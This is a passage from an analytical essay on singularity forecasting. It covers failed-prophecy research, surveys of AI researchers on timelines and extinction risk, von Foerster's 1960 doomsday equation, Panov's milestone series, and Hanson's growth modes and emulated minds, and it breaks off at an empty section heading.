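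In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife from the Chicago area, announced that aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December. Flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter posed as believers to join the group, and paid other observers to do the same. Neither the saucers nor the flood came. Martin then said she had received a new message that God had spared the world because the group had spread so much light. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the psychologists reported that members who had avoided publicity now sought it eagerly. They concluded that deeply committed believers who have one another's support respond to a failed prophecy by trying to convert more people. The case helped launch the theory of cognitive dissonance, which concerns the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or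 with the facts.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared the book with the researchers' notes, which the University of Michigan had recently unsealed. The notes describe energetic recruiting before the predicted flood, including a long attempt to win over five teenage boys. They also show that Riecken, whom the group revered as "Brother Henry", helped to cause what he was there to observe. On the night itself, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out, then returned and announced that his doubts had gone. She wrote the message about the light only after that. Another observer invented messages from aliens. The group soon broke up, and Kelly found no defence of the prophecy in 24 volumes of teachings compiled by Martin's later followers.

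Kelly's claim that Martin recanted is weaker. She told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and her follower Charles Laughead suggested that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted". This sounds more like reinterpreting a prophecy than abandoning it. The historian Aaron Gulyas, in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, thought Kelly had focused too narrowly on recruiting, because Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs in general after the prophecy failed. He also doubted that the flaws in one study do much to undermine the theory of cognitive dissonance. Much of this disagreement depends on what counts as the belief, since belief in the flood prediction ended quickly but Martin believed in messages from space for the rest of her life.

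Other cases give little support to the claim about recruiting. Kelly lists a Pentecostal group that did not try to convert outsiders after its predicted apocalypse did not happen, a Baha'i group that shrank, and two studies in which Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less successfully or less actively after a failed prediction. Influential reviews had concluded that most groups survive such failures, but Kelly replies that surviving groups are easier to find and study than those that disbanded. This is a fair objection to any estimate of how often groups survive, though the Witnesses show that a large movement can outlast several failed predictions.

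If these cases are any guide, many people who expect a singularity would drop the date after an uneventful 2045 but keep their general outlook. They have less reason than Martin's followers to defend a particular day. Laughead had lost his job over his beliefs, whereas most of Kurzweil's readers have only bought a book. Even the original theory applied only to people who had made a serious commitment and had fellow believers around them.

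### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys reach many more people than fieldwork does, and they express dates as probabilities. The longest series on the subject comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which collected answers for its fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in leading AI venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and the analysis included 1,580 of them.

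The survey asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gives a 50 per cent chance of this by 2042. The equivalent date was 2061 in the 2016 round, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that almost all the questions have stayed the same, so a change of wording is unlikely to explain the shift. These researchers moved the date 19 years closer in eight years, whereas groups with failed prophecies usually have to postpone. The researchers probably did so because the machines improved faster than they had expected.

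Still, few of them seem to have a settled forecast. When the survey asked instead when machines could automate every occupation, the 50 per cent date was 2098, which is 56 years later than the date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Yet a machine that could do every task that well could presumably do every job too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats such framing effects as a known weakness of expert surveys, along with the risk that optimists about the field are over-represented.

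The researchers gave an average probability of 18.3 per cent, and a median of 10 per cent, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 5 per cent in the 2023 round. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that about 68 per cent of respondents in that earlier round thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones. Many respondents therefore expect things to go well but also see a real chance of disaster.

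Survey results depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people attending a discussion at Harvard. Before it began, their average answer to a similar question was 50.5 per cent, about three times the average among AI researchers in 2023. People who attend a discussion about extinction are probably more worried than most. The AI Impacts sample has a different bias. Frontier companies publish less than they used to, and Portfolio reports that their staff are probably under-represented.

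The question about disaster combines two of the endings that need separating here, because someone who expects machines to kill everybody could give the same answer as someone who expects them to rule a comfortable humanity for ever. The question also doesn't cover whether the machines would cause further transitions.

Earlier rounds included a few questions about what would happen after machines reach human level. In 2022 the median estimate was a 60 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within thirty years of that point. The median estimate was 80 per cent for a dramatic speed-up in technological progress, perhaps tenfold, over the same period. Most of these researchers evidently expected major changes to continue after machines reached human level. But thirty years is a short time, and the continued growth of machine intelligence could be part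 of the same transition.

Another panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, also placed AI within a longer history. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the panel's median expert expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. That phrase suggests that other centuries have had similarly important technologies, and an impact of that size would fall well short of a singularity.

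A few researchers think that part of the change has already happened. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers, in which 22.3 per cent said that artificial general intelligence already exists and 5.9 per cent said the same of superintelligence. The sample is too small for precise conclusions, but the answers show how believers could come to disagree about whether the singularity is still to come.

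### An end or a passage

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, takes a similar view in *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay. He wrote that humanity was already "past the event horizon", the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing returns, and that life so far felt less strange than one might expect. In his account, each wonder soon becomes routine, and people in the 2030s still love their families and swim in lakes. The change he describes has no obvious last stage. His company sells the technology, which gives him a commercial reason to describe the change as gentle.

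*Antiqua et nova*, the Vatican's January 2025 note on AI, warns against turning to AI for meaning and describes putting a human artefact in God's place as idolatry. Catholics expect Christ to bring history to its end, so for them a superintelligent machine could be at most one more event in history.

Many of the statements about AI that drew attention in September 2026 described an end to humanity. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic with a warning that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". It also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, who says that a 10 per cent chance of this within ten years "seems not an unreasonable estimate", though he adds that nobody knows how to estimate it. *Will AI kill us all—or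 just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects further estimates. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50 per cent, but the cited statement gives no period.

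These numbers apply to different periods and conditions, so they don't measure the same thing. The speakers also volunteered or agreed to speak because they had something to say. Irving's estimate comes from a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade concedes its sample is not representative and contains too many members of safety teams.

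*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". His warning is about humans permanently losing control, which leaves open whether further transitions would follow.

People who expect a singularity describe it sometimes as an end and sometimes as a passage to something further, and their choice may reflect their temperament, their job or the question they were answering. Fieldwork can trace how such beliefs spread from books to virtual worlds and committee reports, and research on prophecy can show how they adapt when a predicted date passes. Neither can show whether the beliefs are true, just as the loyalty of Martin's followers had no bearing on whether the flood would come. AI researchers' forecasts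 for the next few years deserve more weight, because the researchers know how the machines work. But no one has observed a civilisation going through a singularity, so the experts have little more evidence than anyone else about what would follow one.

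## Growth curves that reach infinity on a date

Forecasts from fitted growth curves start from historical data rather than opinions about machines. A researcher collects past figures for population, economic output or major events, finds an equation that closely fits them, and extends it forward. If growth has accelerated strongly enough, the equation reaches infinity on a specific date, called its finite-time singularity. The most famous of these dates, Friday 13 November 2026, has now passed, so anyone can compare the forecast with what happened.

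### The 1960 doomsday equation

The date comes from Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves, and two of his students. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) used 24 estimates of past world population to argue that the human population would approach infinity on that day if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. According to Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), they thought that crowding and competition stop other animals, such as fruit flies in a jar, from multiplying, but that people cooperate, so a larger human population can solve more of its problems and grow faster still.

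This produces hyperbolic growth, which is easy to confuse with exponential growth, as UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) did. In exponential growth, a population increases by the same percentage every year, and every doubling takes the same time. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage itself rises with the size of the population. In the simplest version, a population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate, so the number of people added each year is proportional to the square of the population:

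dN/dt = kN²

Here N is the population, t is the time and k is a constant. Dividing both sides by N² and integrating gives 1/N = k(t* − t), which is the same as

N = C/(t* − t)

where C is 1/k and t* is the date at which N becomes infinite. The time left before t* is always C/N. Whenever the population doubles, the time left halves, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, give the example of a population of two that grows at 2 per cent a year and doubles after 34.65 years. The growth rate then doubles to 4 per cent, so the next doubling takes 17.3 years, the one after that 8.7 years, and so on. The population has to double infinitely many times to reach infinity, but the doubling times add up to 69.3 years.

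The best fit to the historical estimates was very close to the simple curve. It had an exponent of 0.99 instead of exactly 1:

N = 1.79 × 10<sup>11</sup> / (2026.87 − t)<sup>0.99</sup>

The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November 2026, with a margin of error of about five years either way. The table compares the curve with the actual population, in billions, at the start of each year.

| Date | Curve | Actual |
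|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| 13 November 2026 | No finite value | About 8.3 |

The forecast stayed close to the real population for about thirty years. The curve gives 5.5 billion for 1993, which is close to the true figure, and SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) says the real population began to depart from the forecast around that year. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) describes a "Doomsday Conference" that researchers held in Vienna to mark the predicted date.

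### Why the population fell below the curve

The forecast looked accurate for two decades or more after the acceleration behind it had ended. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that population growth peaked in the early 1960s, though nobody knew it then. Von Foerster, he said, "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, put the peak in 1970, at 2.1 per cent a year. The doomsday curve required growth of only about 1.7 per cent that year, so the real population was still growing faster than the curve. By 1993 the curve required almost 3 per cent, and by 2020 more than 14 per cent, while actual growth had fallen to about 1 per cent.

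The demographer Dean Spears, cited in Último Segundo's *Estudo de 1960 previu o fim do mundo em 13 de novembro* (2026), says that von Foerster's model rested on a misreading of what caused the population boom. The population grew faster mainly because fewer people died, especially children, not because women had more babies. Death rates could not keep falling at the same pace forever. Birth rates then fell too, and the global rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level.

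A model by the economist Michael Kremer, which Johansen and Sornette summarise, helps explain both the long acceleration and its end. Kremer assumes that more people produce more new ideas, and that better technology lets the world feed more people. He also assumes that income per person stays at subsistence level, so any extra output supports a larger population. Together, these assumptions give the equation in which growth is proportional to the square of the population. The last assumption fits most of history, but it fails when people become richer and choose to have fewer children. Ideas can keep accumulating after that, but they no longer increase the population, so the feedback loop breaks.

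Von Foerster and his students had asked for much the same outcome. They recommended halving the birth rate and imagined a "people-stat" that would hold the population at a chosen level. It isn't clear how seriously they meant this. MacEachern reports in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that von Foerster had trained as a magician, defended the paper with a straight face against critics who called it absurd, and never wrote about human population again. His papers show that they first planned to write that humanity would "choke" to death, then changed this to "be squeezed", which MacEachern thinks is clearer and funnier. The birth rate did fall by about half, but families in most countries had their own reasons for having fewer children, so it is hard to credit the paper with much of the decline.

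### What happens to an equation at infinity

At t* the equation requires division by zero, so it gives no value for the population. For later dates the simple version gives a negative number of people. The curve also fails in the distant past. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) points out that the 1960 authors calculated when the population would have been one and got a date almost 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The curve doesn't apply that far back, and its infinity in 2026 similarly meant that it wouldn't apply that far ahead.

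Physical systems that follow such equations continue after the singularity. Sornette and Cauwels give the example of a dripping tap. As a drop hangs, its neck gets thinner, which increases the stress on the neck and makes it thin faster. The equations reach a finite-time singularity when the neck breaks and the drop falls. Another drop then starts to form. Sornette and Cauwels find a similar repetition in American house prices, whose growth rate climbed steeply three times before prices fell, in 1979, 1989 and 2006. A process can therefore pass through several singularities of the same kind, though we can't infer from taps and housing markets how often a civilisation might do so.

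Bellina and colleagues argue that the infinity comes from treating growth as continuous. They replace the smooth curve with a model that calculates how many people are added in one year, then uses the new total to calculate the next year's growth. Each step adds a finite number to a finite number, so the population never becomes infinite, and the model still gives values after t*.

Calculating growth in yearly steps removes the infinity but hardly makes the forecast more believable. In Bellina and colleagues' fit to population figures from 1000 to 2020, the smooth curve reaches infinity in about 2084. If the same equation runs in yearly steps from the 2020 population, it gives roughly 175 billion people in 2084 and tens of trillions six years later. It is already too high at the start, when it adds about 120 million people in a year. Bellina and colleagues say this agrees with the actual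 growth between 2020 and 2023, but they put that growth at only 75 million a year. Both versions leave out whatever has been slowing growth down.

### Rounding off the peak

Johansen and Sornette accept that nothing real becomes infinite but still think the date is informative. They compare human growth to a coin spinning on a table. As the coin settles, it moves faster and faster, and an ideal coin would complete infinitely many rotations in a finite time. Air resistance and friction stop a real coin only shortly before the time the equation gives. Johansen and Sornette argue that limited space and resources would similarly round off the peak of the population curve without preventing the change to a new regime.

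They examined world population and economic output over two thousand years, along with six stock-market indices. A plain hyperbolic curve with an adjustable exponent put the population singularity at 2078. They then added oscillations that speed up as the date approaches and repeated the fit with a few points removed from either end of the data, which gave a range of 2052 ± 10. By their account, the slowdown since 1970 began about 80 years before the projected date, only 4 per cent of the period they studied, so humanity may already be in the transition.

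Johansen and Sornette took the early slowdown in growth as a sign that the singularity was near, but continued acceleration would have confirmed their curve too, which is a problem for their argument. The oscillations also add three adjustable quantities to a curve fitted to few data points, so a closer fit is not surprising. When Johansen and Sornette used only data up to 1970, the results were clearly different.

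Their stock-market curve allows a more direct test. On this curve, the Dow Jones index would reach between 36,000 and 40,000 by 2018 to 2020, and 100,000 in 2026. They warned readers to be very skeptical of this extrapolation. The index ended 2020 at about 30,600 and first passed 40,000 in 2024.

Johansen and Sornette write that the present era will end irreversibly and that familiar kinds of innovation can't prevent this, because innovation drives the acceleration. They think another transition could follow. After the present era, they describe a severe recession on a damaged planet, a smooth move to an economy in balance with nature, and a society that values knowledge over material goods. They also consider the colonisation of other planets, perhaps by humans who have evolved to be better suited to space. In that case, growth might accelerate again after a period of consolidation and end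 in a new finite-time singularity, probably centuries from now.

### Dates that move with the forecaster

A fitted date also depends on when the forecaster lived. Bellina and colleagues, who credit the observation to the 1960 paper, say that someone with data up to Charlemagne's time, around 800, would have expected the singularity 300 years later, and someone in Napoleon's day only 30 years later. Both predicted dates passed, and the population remained finite.

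The later fits have not settled on one date either. The 1960 curve put infinity 66 years ahead. Johansen and Sornette, with data to 1998, put it 54 years ahead, and Bellina and colleagues, with data to 2020, put it 64 years ahead. The groups used different methods and periods, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but over six decades the predicted date has moved nearly six decades later. This happens with a hyperbola once growth stops accelerating, because the time left until infinity depends on the current growth rate, and a rate of 1 or 2 per cent always puts infinity decades away.

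Other series give other dates. Bellina and colleagues get 2048 for world economic output. Korotayev had estimated 2005 for output per person, and Bellina and colleagues regard its closeness to the 2008 financial crisis as a coincidence. American patents have no such date because their number has grown exponentially since about 1860, which is too slow to reach infinity on any date. Patents are an imperfect measure of invention, but of all these series they are the most closely related to technology.

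David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, added random shocks to this kind of equation in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) and fitted it to estimates of world economic output going back to 10,000 BC. In his model, a plague or a lucky discovery changes the size of the economy, which changes how fast it grows afterwards, so every simulated history follows a different path. The typical path still reaches infinity, with a median date of 2047. Shocks can bring the date forward or push it back, but they don't change the tendency of a larger economy to grow faster.

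Roodman also extended the model to include natural resources that production can use up. Output may then soar and later fall towards zero. He did not believe that the economy would become infinite, but he took the results as evidence that long-run growth is unstable. If he is right, we should not expect steady growth or a permanent plateau by default, although the model cannot predict what people would do during an explosion in output or after a collapse.

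### Milestones of evolution and history

Some writers apply the same mathematics to major events instead of to people or money. They list turning points from the origin of life to the present and measure the gaps between them, which shrink over time. The forecaster Theodore Modis compiled one such list, which Kurzweil used. The version that Bellina and colleagues reproduce has 27 entries, from the formation of the Milky Way to the internet. Another list, by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, includes the Cambrian explosion, when most of the main animal groups appeared, as well as the rise of mammals, farming and the information revolution.

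Panov (2011), in *Post-singular Evolution and Post-singular Civilizations*, argues that each phase is shorter than the last by about the same factor. The lengths of the phases therefore add up to a finite total, as the doubling times do in the population example, and he calculates that the sequence ends in 2004, give or take 15 years. Later fits put the date at 2027 for his list and 2029 for the Modis and Kurzweil list. In these fits, each phase lasts about half the time remaining before the final date. Bellina and colleagues refitted both lists and got 2016 for Panov's and 2058 for the other, the latter with a margin of almost 18 years. They attribute the 2016 date, which had already passed, to the series they fitted ending around 1950.

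They again offer a step-by-step version, in which the next milestones after the internet arrive in about 2045 and 2065, so the second comes after the supposed singularity. The steps don't solve the problem here, because each gap is about two-thirds of the one before, and gaps that shrink like this have a finite sum. If the procedure continued indefinitely, infinitely many milestones would occur by about 2103.

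A more basic objection is that people choose the milestones. They know the recent past in more detail than the remote past, so they tend to divide it more finely. If someone chooses one event from a billion years ago, one from a hundred million, one from ten million and so on down to last year, the gaps shrink tenfold each time and converge on the date of writing, whether that is 2026 or 1500. The actual lists give some grounds for suspicion. The version of Panov's list in Bellina and colleagues gives the collapse of the communist bloc the same weight as the Cambrian explosion. The other list combines the invention of zero and the fall of Rome in one entry, though they have little in common except their approximate date.

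Panov explains in a note to *Singularity of Evolution and Post-singular Development in the Big History Perspective* (2020) that he took the events from the literature on fossils and from periods proposed by historians and other scholars, and that shifting a date by up to 30 per cent would not change his basic conclusions. Using other people's periods makes deliberate selection less likely. But those scholars were also looking back from the late twentieth century, and errors in choosing the events could still affect his conclusions even if small errors in the dates would not.

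Panov adds that several arguments point to nearly the same date, including his milestones, von Foerster's doomsday equation and Vinge's forecast. This agreement is weaker than it looks, because Vinge reasoned mainly from progress in computing and the other two curves measure different things. Von Foerster's equation has the number of people rising hyperbolically, while in Panov's series only the rate of new milestones rises that way and their total number climbs much more slowly. Bellina and colleagues criticise earlier writers for treating the population and milestone patterns as the product of a single process.

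### A slowdown or a crisis

Even if the date is meaningful, it has two main interpretations. Modis and Andrey Korotayev, a Russian scholar who studies long-term social change, think growth must slow down rather than explode. On Modis's S-shaped curve, the slowing starts at the midpoint. Before then, an S-curve and a hyperbola can look very similar, so the same milestones might fit either.

On this interpretation, the singularity is the period when transitions arrive most frequently. Afterwards they become rarer but need not stop. A symmetrical S-curve has as many transitions after its midpoint as before it, so if the midpoint is near the present, about half are still to come. The gaps between them would lengthen from decades to centuries and then to much longer periods. Slower change would make each transition harder to notice, and people living in one of the later gaps might well believe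 that major change had ended.

The figures favour a slowdown in population growth. Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026) reports a United Nations projection that the population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline gently. Technology could still behave differently. Johansen and Sornette show that capital and technology can reinforce each other strongly enough to produce a finite-time singularity even if the population is constant, and some models of self-improving AI rely on a similar loop.

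Panov believes that each turning point in his series resolved an earlier crisis. Because the turning points crowd together near t*, he calls the singularity "a crisis of crises", and he treats it as a period covering roughly the first half of this century. In his view, a civilisation can survive it only by finding effective ways to deter violence, limiting its consumption, putting the interests of the planet above those of companies and states, and making care for the environment almost instinctive. Otherwise it will decline or perish. He doesn't claim to know whether humanity will change quickly enough.

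The survivors then face further crises. Panov thinks they could not escape into space at once, because a few decades of advanced technology would not be enough time to gather the resources to settle it. They would have to live within the limits of their own planet for a long time. He thinks science would eventually begin to stall because new discoveries cost more as the problems get harder, ethical objections rule out some research, and a field may run out of important questions. He doubts that any field has really run out, but thinks the belief that one has could do damage. Fewer discoveries would reduce public interest and then funding, which would lead to even fewer discoveries. This loop might make science decline faster than the people involved could respond.

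Panov calls this an "information crisis", a term he takes from the novelist Stanisław Lem, who predicted one in the 1960s. He thinks it could spread from science to the whole culture as people felt they had reached a dead end. There might be several ways out, including the creation of artificial intelligence, but he develops only one, contact with other civilisations. Their messages might contain the histories, arts and religions of millions of societies, and interpreting them could occupy people for thousands of years. He adds that this source of knowledge must eventually run out too, though he cannot say how or when. Meanwhile, civilisations in contact might form a galactic culture, a new level of organisation above any single society, and this too might be only a stage.

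Almost none of this sequence comes from the curve, which implies at most that the old pattern of shrinking gaps has to end. Panov's case for an information crisis rests on the rising cost of research and on an analogy with earlier ways of understanding the world, such as myth and philosophy, each of which lost its leading role to something else. He acknowledges that such reasoning can suggest a hypothesis but not prove one, and that evolution may work differently after the singularity.

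The two interpretations differ about the near future. Modis and Korotayev predict that the gaps between milestones will lengthen, while Panov predicts a severe global crisis that some civilisations would not survive. But it would take decades to observe several more gaps, and historians would have to agree on which events counted. A quiet century would not clearly refute Panov, because he also expects growth to level off in any civilisation that survives the crisis.

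## Past growth eras and the case for more than one further transition

Curves like von Foerster's describe human history as a single acceleration. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, divides it into a few long periods, which he calls growth modes, each with its own fairly steady growth rate. If he is right, the economy has already been through several transitions, and their spacing might indicate when the next will come and how soon another would follow.

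### Foraging, farming and industry

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) uses estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce in a year. Direct figures go back only a century or two, so the economic historian Brad De Long had inferred earlier values from population. Most people lived close to subsistence, so twice as many people produced about twice as much. Hanson replaced De Long's oldest figures with newer estimates of about ten thousand human ancestors two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BC. The final series has 54 points.

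He then fitted a combination of exponential curves to these points, measuring errors on a logarithmic scale so that a 10 per cent error counted as much in the Stone Age as in 1990. In the simplest version, the curves are added together. All of them are present from the start, but the faster-growing ones begin too small to notice until they overtake the slower ones.

Four curves fitted well. The third, which doubled every 58 years and led from 1730 to 1903, matched no obvious way of life and seemed to be there only because the industrial revolution was more gradual than a simple sum allows. Hanson therefore preferred a version with three curves and a formula that lets each changeover be sharp or slow:

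C = (x<sup>a</sup> + y<sup>a</sup>)<sup>1/a</sup>

Here x is the old part of the economy, y is the new part, and a is a number chosen to fit the data. If a is 1, the parts simply add up. A larger value makes the switch more abrupt, and a value near zero makes it very gradual. The best-fitting value of a was 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry. Hanson argues that the switch to farming was more abrupt because farmers competed with foragers for land and labour, whereas industry and farming helped each other.

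| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the larger part | Doublings of world product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | More than 9.2 by 2000 |

The economy was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, not every 6.3 years. He thought it was still in a long transition and would grow faster as the industrial part took over.

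On these figures, farming grew about 250 times faster than foraging, and industry about 145 times faster than farming. Hanson adds an earlier jump, from the growth of animal brains to the growth of the forager population. The largest brains had doubled in size roughly every 34 million years, and the forager population grew about 150 times faster. If the next jump resembles one of these three, the economy's doubling time would fall from 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. In his worked example, the new growth mode becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years.

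Hanson later widened the estimate to between a week and a month. In the same passage, he starts from a 15-year doubling time and a jump of 60 to 250 times, but those numbers give three weeks to three months. The shorter range fits only with a starting doubling time of 6.3 years.

### Working the pattern forward

*The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016), a book about a future of emulated minds, uses a rounder figure of seven to ten doublings for each past era. If the economy started to double every month and the next era lasted as many doublings, that era would end in less than a year, with the economy between 128 and 1,024 times larger. Another transition would then be due. The table gives the length of the next era for other doubling times, and for twenty doublings, which is more than any era so far has lasted.

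| Doubling time | 7 doublings | 10 doublings | 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 14 weeks | 20 weeks | 40 weeks |
| 1 month | 7 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 1 year | 7 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 2 years | 14 years | 20 years | 40 years |

The number of doublings makes little practical difference. Even if the monthly mode lasted for fifty doublings, it would end in about four years. The conclusion depends much more on whether growth becomes that fast and whether another mode is available afterwards.

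If the growth mode after monthly doubling is again 60 to 250 times faster, the economy would double every three to twelve hours, and ten doublings would take at most five days. In the mode after that, it would double in minutes or seconds. If each era lasted ten doublings and each jump were 60-fold, infinitely many eras would fit into about ten months and five days from the start of the monthly mode. Roodman (2020) remarks in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that a cascade of such revolutions would end in a singularity even though growth within each mode is only exponential.

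That can't happen in a physical economy, so the pattern must eventually break. The jumps could get smaller, the eras could get longer, or there could be no further mode. Hanson accepts this and expects physical limits to end the series, perhaps within decades of the next transition. But we can't tell from the pattern whether it will break after one more transition or after five.

### What Hanson expects after the age of em

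Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes one candidate for the next era. An em is a computer model of a particular human brain, accurate enough to behave as that person would and do the same work. Because ems can be copied, factories could make workers as quickly as they make machines. Hanson expects the first ems within roughly a century. In his scenario, the em economy then doubles about every month, and most of that growth comes from making more ems. Ordinary humans can no longer earn wages, so they live on their investments.

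Hanson thinks this era might last only "a year or two", after which the economy could be ready to change again, perhaps to a mode in which it doubles in hours. He calls such predictions "clearly fantastic" and says they rest on a few data points and on poorly understood regularities.

A typical em would think about a thousand times faster than a human, so a year or two on the calendar could feel like millennia to it. A career that felt a century long to the em would take only about five weeks, during which the economy might double just once. Retired humans might therefore remember the whole era as a brief period between two transitions, while many ems would live and retire without seeing one.

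Hanson is much vaguer about what comes next. In a 2016 interview, *Q&A with Robin Hanson* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy), he said that "something else may happen, I know not what". His blog post *A Post-Em-Era Hint* offers his most specific suggestion, based on a pair of inventions in calculation and communication that appeared around the middle of each past era. Foragers developed reasoning and language, farmers developed mathematics and writing, and industrial societies developed computers and electronic communication. None of these changed the growth rate at the time, but it is hard to imagine the next era without them. Ems might similarly invent a language for expressing brain states directly, or better betting markets for pooling what they know. Hanson describes this as crude speculation from three cases. He guesses at inventions that might prepare for a new era but doesn't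 describe the era itself.

In another post, *Researcher returns diminish*, he argues that the age of em would last at least five doublings and perhaps twenty. If half of all growth comes from making more ems, the economy doubles twice for each step of technical progress, so ten steps take twenty doublings. At one doubling a month, even twenty doublings would take less than two years.

The argument from past growth doesn't require ems. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later post in which Hanson allows that the next economy may run on AI of "more alien forms" and again suggests that a further transition might come within a year or two.

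### How well the pattern holds up

Hanson tested his method by pretending he had no data after 1900. The four-curve version then predicted that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold. The three-curve version, which he prefers, predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the changeover to industry in 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the method predicts dates less well than growth rates. Both tests concern growth within a mode that had already begun, so neither shows that the method can predict a new mode.

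A harder test is to forecast the industrial era from Hanson's figures for foraging and farming alone, as a scholar in 1600 would have had to do. If growth had sped up by the same factor as in the previous transition, the new economy would have doubled about every four years. The actual figure was about 15 years, which is a respectable result for a forecast from a single case, given that the farming economy took about nine centuries to double. The forecast of timing would have been much worse, because if farming had lasted for as many doublings as foraging, industry would have taken over around AD 3200.

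The rule about timing also failed for the industrial era. If that era had lasted for as many doublings as the two earlier human eras, the next transition should have come in 1976 or 1996, before Hanson revised his paper in 2000. He got later dates, between 2067 and 2120, by counting the doublings differently. That may be a better measure, but he considered it alongside one that had already given the wrong answer, and with so few eras it is easy to find some count that puts the next transition in the future.

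Growth since then has not sped up as he expected. On his preferred formula, the world economy should have doubled about every 13 years after 2000. By Roodman's figures, it took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. World growth was faster in the 1960s than in the 2000s or 2010s. This slowdown is evidence against the fitted figure of 6.3 years, and therefore against the estimate of about two weeks. It doesn't rule out a jump, because a new mode would be invisible until it was large.

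Hanson has only two estimates for the first 1.25 million years. These alone give a doubling about every 220,000 years, so the fitted value of 224,000 adds little information. Growth could have stopped and restarted many times between the two estimates. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson concedes that the data on early eras are "pretty poor", but he also derives a prediction that archaeologists could check. His model requires growth to have picked up smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was established. This rules out a revolution in human behaviour about 50,000 years ago, comparable to the later ones, which some archaeologists have argued for. Hanson thinks recent findings favour the smooth increase.

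His list of earlier modes is weaker still. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he extends it back to a period that began some ten billion years ago, when genomes doubled about every half billion years. That starting date is more than five billion years before the Earth formed.

### One curve or several

The growth modes may not exist. Hanson's preferred model missed his data by 1.7 per cent on average, compared with 10 per cent for a hyperbola, but it would be expected to fit more closely because it has eight adjustable numbers and the hyperbola has about three. Roodman's smooth curve, which allows for random shocks, fits similar data well. Most of the observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of his model's predictions, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like gentle ripples on his graph.

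The smooth curve fits worst in the period with the best data. American output per person has grown by a steady 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, as one would expect within one of Hanson's modes, whereas hyperbolic growth would have accelerated. A comment on researcher Ben Garfinkel's critical post *Does economic history point toward a singularity* points out that people on every side of this dispute rarely address how to measure how well a curve fits. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, suggests in *A note on historical economic growth* that perfect information might reveal a mixture, with smooth acceleration in some periods and distinct modes in others.

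If a single smooth process produced all the growth, there would be no separate eras in which to count doublings, and so no basis for calculating a transition after the next one. Further changes as large as industrialization might still happen, but they would merge into one another, and the boundaries between them would be partly arbitrary. Karnofsky expects dramatic growth this century on either view, but sees no strong reason for new growth modes to follow a regular pattern.

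### Hall's objection

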